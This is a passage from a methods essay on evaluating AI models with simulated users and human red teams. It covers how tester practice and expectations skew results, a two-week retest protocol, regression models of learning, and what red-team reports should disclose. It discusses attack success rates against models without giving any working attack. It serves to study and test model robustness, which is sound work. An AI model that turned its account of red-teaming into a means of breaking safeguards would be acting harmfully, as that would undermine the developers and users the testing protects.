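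Simulated users may also react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users' replies with what real people had written at the same point in WildChat conversations. People disputed 20.5% of assistant replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator disputed 27.1% of both kinds. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to defend. Such a simulator could hide a model's errors the way expert testers do. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted more like people, but disputed the assistant's replies too often.

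The evidence is more encouraging for broad rankings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models, then used GPT-4o to play each person. The simulated and human scores had a correlation of at least 0.98. But this correlation is based on only four models, and one version of the simulation swapped the top two.

Simulated users matched individual people poorly. Those who held their own conversations chose the same favourite model as their human counterparts 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They ranked the model listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2%, a bias that people did not share. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, which kept this bias from determining the overall ranking.

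Training a simulator on real conversations can help. Chang and colleagues trained one on conversations about 60% of their questions, then tested how well it predicted people's accuracy on the rest. The table shows the correlations.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

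The untrained simulator was worse than testing the model alone. The trained simulator was better than testing the model alone, but only slightly for Llama.

Simulated users pass for human more easily with human judges than with trained detection programs. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged 72% of transcripts from the full simulator to be human, compared with 75% of real ones, though with only 16 transcripts of each kind, the study could not rule out a moderate difference. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), Gul, Laban and colleagues required a simulated conversation to follow its instructions and fool at least one of three detectors. Their new simulator did both 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to act as a user, fooled a detector in only 10.2% of conversations.

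A simulator can write convincing messages and still lead the model to succeed too often. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks. Simulated users are also a poor way to estimate practised performance, because a tester that never learns can't show how much real users would gain from practice.

### Why the tester should not be the only judge

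People can score identical answers differently depending on what they expect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each used one of six models for three tasks. Each person first read a description that was accurate, or that named a stronger or weaker model. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close.

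The descriptions also changed how people prompted. When inventing funny acronyms, people who expected a weak model sent fewer but longer messages and worked with it more collaboratively. Those who expected a strong model gave more orders and submitted text closer to the model's wording. The acronym task always came last, so the difference may have grown with time rather than depended on the kind of task. Hiding a model's name from testers can therefore keep their expectations from affecting their prompts as well as their ratings.

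The quality of the finished work depended on the model's actual capability, and the description had no clear effect. Quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in capability. It rose by 0.14 with each step from an understated to an accurate to an overstated description (p = 0.276). The confidence interval for the description's effect is roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so a modest effect is still possible.

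Changes in people's ratings were almost unrelated to the quality of their work but strongly related to whether the model had met expectations. This is a problem for any study that tracks ratings over time, because practice changes what testers expect. Someone who has learned what a model can do may give the same answer a lower rating in the third week than in the first.

A separate judge who is not told the model, the tester or the date avoids this problem, but may still be inaccurate. In the 162-person study, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about the same as the raters' scores did with one another. Averaging several judges' scores would reduce the noise.

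Testers also know things that a separate judge may not, such as what they were trying to achieve. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures as successful. The check may have rejected valid solutions, but participants could not see the database, so they may have missed a wrong refund. A tester's rating is good evidence of satisfaction, but a blind judge who can see the records is better placed to decide whether the task succeeded.

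## How should an interactive safety evaluation be designed and reported?

To find out whether a new model is harder to break than an old one, a red team should attack both in the same week, in random order, and include some people who have never attacked either. Retesting the old model adds a lot of work, but without it the team can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the testers.

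### Deciding what to measure

A claim that a new model is "safer" can mean several things, so the team should write down exactly what it will estimate before testing starts. For example, it could estimate the difference between the two models in the share of tasks that testers with 20 hours' practice complete within 30 minutes, with the product's normal safeguards on. A team interested in first-use performance would use testers with no practice instead.

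The success rate also depends on the unit used to measure it. In OpenAI's human red-teaming test, Guo and colleagues found that the success rate against GPT-5-Mini was more than 20 times as high per task as per attempt. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a fully specified statistical target an "estimand" and warns that without one, researchers can change their question after seeing the data.

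The team also has to define success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied eight scoring methods to identical model outputs. The papers often took their success criteria from earlier datasets or scoring programs without stating them. The choice of method and cutoff could change the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiments covered only two models and two kinds of attack, so it is unclear how often the ranking would change.

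Teams also need a rule for counting unclear cases. In a pilot by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, annotators judged whether chatbots had broken their rules, for example by revealing the plot of a television series. In one set of 741 judgements, which covered both ordinary use and red-teaming, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The violation rate is 25% if the unclear cases count as no, 29% if they are dropped, and 40% if they count as yes. Changing this rule between two versions could by itself create a 15-point difference in the violation rate.

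### Who tests which model, and when

The following protocol compares two versions over two weeks.

1. Fix the exact version, settings and safeguards of both models for the whole test.
2. Recruit one pool of testers and randomly choose half to start in week 1 and half in week 2.
3. In week 1, have the early joiners attack the old model.
4. In week 2, have everyone attack both models in random order, without telling them which is which.
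5. Give testers a new task for every attempt, and match the tasks for difficulty across models and weeks.
6. Have people who don't know the model, tester or week score the results.

The random start dates make the early and late joiners comparable. In week 2, both groups attack the same old model on the same days, so a difference between their first results that week shows the effect of the early joiners' extra practice. If everyone started together, the team could not separate the effect of practice from that of anything else that changed between the weeks, such as a new attack technique spreading online.

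Releases may be months apart, which makes random start dates impractical. The team can still recruit newcomers for each release and keep an older version in the test. The newcomers may know more about AI than the original testers did when they started, but each group attacks the old and new models during the same period.

The retest works only if the old model stays the same. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, with labels that identify both the model and its configuration. If a developer quietly strengthens the old model's filters after week 1, the retest will understate both the testers' learning and the new model's improvement.

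Testers should get new tasks because those who repeat a task can reuse whatever worked last time. Guo and colleagues never gave a tester the same type of task twice. Some of their 19 types were probably harder than others, so a team should pair tasks that had similar success rates in a pilot, then randomly assign the tasks in each pair to the models.

Randomizing the order in which people test the models spreads the effects of general practice evenly between them, but it can't correct for people learning more from one model than from the other. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise that used both random order and blinding. Forty people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings that gave it different amounts of computation for reasoning, without knowing which setting they faced. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts for each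 success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle settings were nearly tied, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

Because the order was random, practice is unlikely to explain why the highest setting took twice as many attempts as the lowest. Chance is harder to rule out because each average comes from only 20 successful prompts and has a margin of error of at least 40%. The published results also don't separate early attempts from late ones, so they don't show how much the testers learned.

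### A worked example of a retest

Suppose the early joiners succeed in 30% of their attempts on the old model in week 1. In week 2, the same testers attack both models and succeed in 45% of attempts on the old model and 30% on the new one. Comparing the old model's week 1 rate with the new model's week 2 rate would make the new model appear no safer.

The fair comparison is between the two week 2 results, 45% and 30%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

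- Old model, week 2: 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82
- New model, week 2: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

The testers' odds of success are about 1.9 times as high on the old model as on the new one. Their odds on the old model also rose by a factor of 1.9 between the two weeks. The testers' practice therefore offset the new model's greater safety, so the original comparison showed no change.

If practice helps equally against both models, unpractised testers would succeed against the new model about 18% of the time, down from 30% against the old one, even though the developer's red team recorded 30% both times.

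These figures are uncertain. With each percentage based on 200 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 24 points for the 15-point difference in week 2, and about 1.3 to 2.9 for the odds ratio.

### What the newcomers add

The retest may exaggerate the new model's advantage. The early joiners spent a week learning how the old model behaved, and some of what they learned may not work on the new one. The developer may also have trained the new model on these testers' week 1 attacks, which would protect it from them more than from other testers.

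The late joiners have neither problem, so their results help explain the early joiners' 45% and 30%. The table lists four possible results from the first model each late joiner attacks.

| Newcomers, old model | Newcomers, new model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | The new model is harder to break, and practice helps about equally against both |
| 30% | 25% | The new model is somewhat harder to break, and knowledge of the old model widened the gap in the retest |
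| 30% | 30% | The new model is no harder for newcomers, and the gap in the retest comes from practice that helped only against the old model |
| 45% | 30% | The new model is harder to break, but something other than practice raised success on the old one, such as easier tasks or more lenient scoring |

If newcomers score 30% on both models, the developer should be cautious about claiming progress. People who spend a week attacking the new model may learn its weaknesses too and reach 45%. Those weaknesses may instead be harder to learn, which would make the new model safer against practised attackers. The team can find out by giving some testers a week of practice on the new model and then testing them again.

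### A statistical model of practice

Comparing weekly averages wastes information, because testers may improve within a week and may make different numbers of attempts. A regression can use every attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let M be 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and let n be the attempt's place in the tester's whole sequence, counting both models. Then:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βM + γ log n + δ(M × log n) + u + v

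The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The table explains the terms on the right.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Log-odds that an average tester succeeds on an average task at the first attempt, against the old model |
| β | Difference between the new and old models at the first attempt; a negative value means the new one is harder to break |
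| γ | Effect of practice against the old model; doubling the number of attempts multiplies the odds by 2 to the power γ |
| δ | Extra effect of practice against the new model, called the interaction |
| u | How much better or worse than average this tester is |
| v | How much easier or harder than average this task is |

The last two terms are random effects, which means the regression assumes that testers' skills and tasks' difficulties each follow a bell curve, and estimates how widely each varies. Without these terms, the regression would treat 2,000 attempts by 20 people as 2,000 independent pieces of evidence.

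The interaction term, δ, shows whether the gap between the models changes with practice. At attempt n, the difference in log-odds is β + δ log n. The table uses natural logarithms and invented values of α = −2.2, β = −1, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1.

| Attempt | Success, old model | Success, new model | Odds on old model relative to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 4% | 2.7 times |
| 10th | 15% | 8% | 2.2 times |
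| 100th | 22% | 14% | 1.7 times |

The new model is harder to break throughout, but its advantage shrinks as testers learn. A single figure for how much safer it is would be misleading unless the team also stated how much practice the testers had. By the formula, the advantage would disappear after about 22,000 attempts, but a team whose testers made only 100 should not rely on that prediction.

The formula treats practice on the old model as equally useful against the new one. A team with enough data can replace log n with two measures of practice, one counting all of a tester's attempts and the other only those on the current model. Testers who joined early and those who joined late have different combinations of the two counts, which helps the regression separate general skill from knowledge of one model.

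Researchers already use regressions with random effects in AI evaluation. Feffer and colleagues used one to analyse their simulated attacks, with random effects for the type of harm, the source of the instructions and the target model, but they included no term for practice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies similar regressions to benchmarks and shows that they can also estimate each question's difficulty. A red team would need to add the practice terms and check that they fit its data.

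### Why one fixed order is not enough

If every tester tries the old model first and the new one second, no regression can separate the effect of practice from the difference between the models. Suppose each tester makes 50 attempts on each model in that order, and the average success rate is 30% on both. This result is equally consistent with no learning and no difference in reliability between the models, with practice doubling the odds of success while the new model halved them, and with practice tripling the odds while the new model cut them to a third.

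Software may still produce an estimate by extending the learning curve from the first 50 attempts into the next 50 and comparing the new model's results with that prediction. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether testers would have continued along exactly that curve.

To estimate the interaction without this assumption, the team needs results from unpractised and practised testers on both models. In week 1, unpractised testers test the old model. The early joiners are practised by their second week, when they test both models. The late joiners provide the results for unpractised testers on the new model.

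### When one curve does not fit everyone

A smooth average curve can hide sudden jumps by individual testers. Suppose ten testers each succeed 10% of the time until they discover an approach that works, and 70% of the time afterwards. If one tester discovers it each day, the average rises by 6 points a day. After five days it reaches 40%, but no individual tester succeeds at that rate, because five succeed 70% of the time and the other five still succeed 10% of the time.

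This matters most when one strong attacker can do serious harm. The team should plot each tester's results separately before trusting the average. It can also add a random effect to γ so that the effect of practice varies between testers, but this still assumes everyone's curve has the same basic shape.

Using log n assumes that testers gain as much from going from 1 attempt to 10 as from 10 to 100, and it can't represent testers who improve and then get tired. A simple check is to replace log n with separate estimates for early, middle and late attempts. If the estimated difference between the AI models changes a lot, the team should report both analyses.

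### How many testers are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 30%, a team needs about 160 independent attempts on each model. Attempts by one person are not independent, however, and the new model may be much harder for some testers than for others. If the gap between the models varies from tester to tester with a standard deviation of 15 points, a rough calculation gives two ways to reach the same 80% chance:

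- 24 testers making 10 attempts on each model, or 480 attempts in total
- 12 testers making 40 attempts on each model, or 960 attempts in total

Recruiting more people is therefore more efficient than asking the same people for more attempts. Checking whether newcomers see a smaller gap than practised testers is much harder. If the true gaps were 5 and 15 points, the team would need about 107 people in each group. A small team should still include newcomers, but report their result with a confidence interval and not treat the lack of a clear difference as proof that the groups agree.

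Time is often the tighter limit. METR (2026) notes that rigorous trials can take many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the biology trial that METR's article discusses. A red team with time for only one week of testing should skip week 1 of the protocol and keep week 2, because week 2 compares both models side by side, while week 1 mainly helps to measure learning.

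*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* favours rich description over statistical power, partly because regulators do not currently need a single go/no-go answer from uplift studies. This is sensible for a ten-person pilot, and chat logs and interviews can help explain why a red team's success rate changed. But description alone cannot support a developer's claim that its new model is harder to break, because that claim is quantitative.

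### What the 2026 trial guidelines cover

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 recommendations for experiments that compare people with and without AI. Several also apply to red-teaming comparisons.

| Guideline | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| 4 | Register the plan in advance and report any departures from it |
| 8 | Plan in advance how to analyse differences between groups, including "temporal learning effects" |
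| 9 | Calculate the sample size, allowing about four times as many people for interactions |
| 12 | Measure skill with AI and subject expertise before assigning people to groups, and balance the groups on both |
| 16 | Hide the condition from scorers, and report how well they agree |
| 29 | Check whether learning, task order or changes to the AI system affect the result |

The guidelines mention practice and order, but mainly as things to analyse. They don't recommend varying the order, checking for carryover, adding newcomers at later stages or retesting an earlier model. An appendix lists improvement through practice as a threat and gives the example of an eight-week coding study in which both groups get better. In a trial with separate groups, improvement cancels out if it is the same in both, but it doesn't cancel out when one team tests successive models.

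The guidelines also treat red-teaming as a separate method that looks for worst-case failures and does not randomise people. That describes many exercises, but the o1-preview study shows that red teams can randomise the order of conditions. The guidelines are a starting point, and their developers acknowledge that nobody has yet run pilots to test whether following them improves research.

For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a significance threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, but this may suit safety comparisons poorly. In the example above, it raises the number of independent attempts needed on each model from about 160 to 270. A strict threshold makes sense before claiming that a model has become safer, but it also makes it easier to miss that a model has become less safe, which may be the worse mistake. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect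 sizes and confidence intervals, and a red team should give these more weight than the threshold.

### Should attackers be allowed to learn?

Real attackers practise, share tips and reuse whatever works. A safety test that removes the effect of evaluators' learning could therefore make a model look safer than it will be after release.

This objection is right when the question is how badly a model could fail. Suppose a developer will release a model only if practised attackers succeed less than 25% of the time. In the worked example, they succeed against the new model 30% of the time, so it fails the test, and the developer would be wrong to use the newcomers' 18% instead. Even 30% may be too low, because the testers had spent an extra week on the old model. To estimate the worst case, the developer should give its strongest testers more time with the new model, let them share methods, and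 report the best result as well as the average.

But a comparison of versions still has to give both models equally practised attackers. In the worked example, a developer that saw only that testers broke both versions 30% of the time might abandon a safeguard that works. Unequal practice can also make a new model look safer when it isn't. If practised testers break the old model 45% of the time and beginners break the new one 30% of the time, the new model looks safer, but the beginners might have broken the old one 30% of the time too.

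Correcting for what attackers have learned means testing the old model again with the same attackers, so that their skill counts against both versions, rather than subtracting their learning from the results. A team can run this comparison first, with no sharing between attackers, to see whether the new model is harder to break than the old one. It can then let the attackers pool their methods to see how well the new model withstands them.

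### What a report must disclose

Readers often lack the basic facts they need to judge a comparison. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no standard for disclosing the details of red-teaming exercises. The main part of *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers only benchmarks, although an appendix lists participants' training and earlier experience with AI among the details uplift studies should report. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' published reports often don't reveal whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week.

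Some of this information is easy to collect. After each scenario, NIST's pilot asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether they had needed to change their strategy. Logs provide more reliable counts, but the answers about strategy can help explain a rising success rate.

A report on a comparison between versions should include at least the following. None of it requires publishing a working attack.

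- The quantity the test aimed to estimate, and the kind of attacker the testers represent
- The exact versions, settings and safeguards of both models, and any changes during the test
- How many people took part, their skill with AI and in the subject, and their earlier practice on each model
- The instructions, training, pay and time they received, and whether they could share methods
- The order in which they attacked the models, and how the team matched and assigned tasks
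- The definition of success, the treatment of unclear cases, and whether scorers knew which model they were judging
- The number of attempts and successes for each model at each stage of practice, with newcomers shown separately
- How many testers dropped out or left tasks unfinished, for each model
- The statistical analysis, its margins of error, and which parts the team planned in advance
- Whether the developer trained the new model on attacks by the same testers
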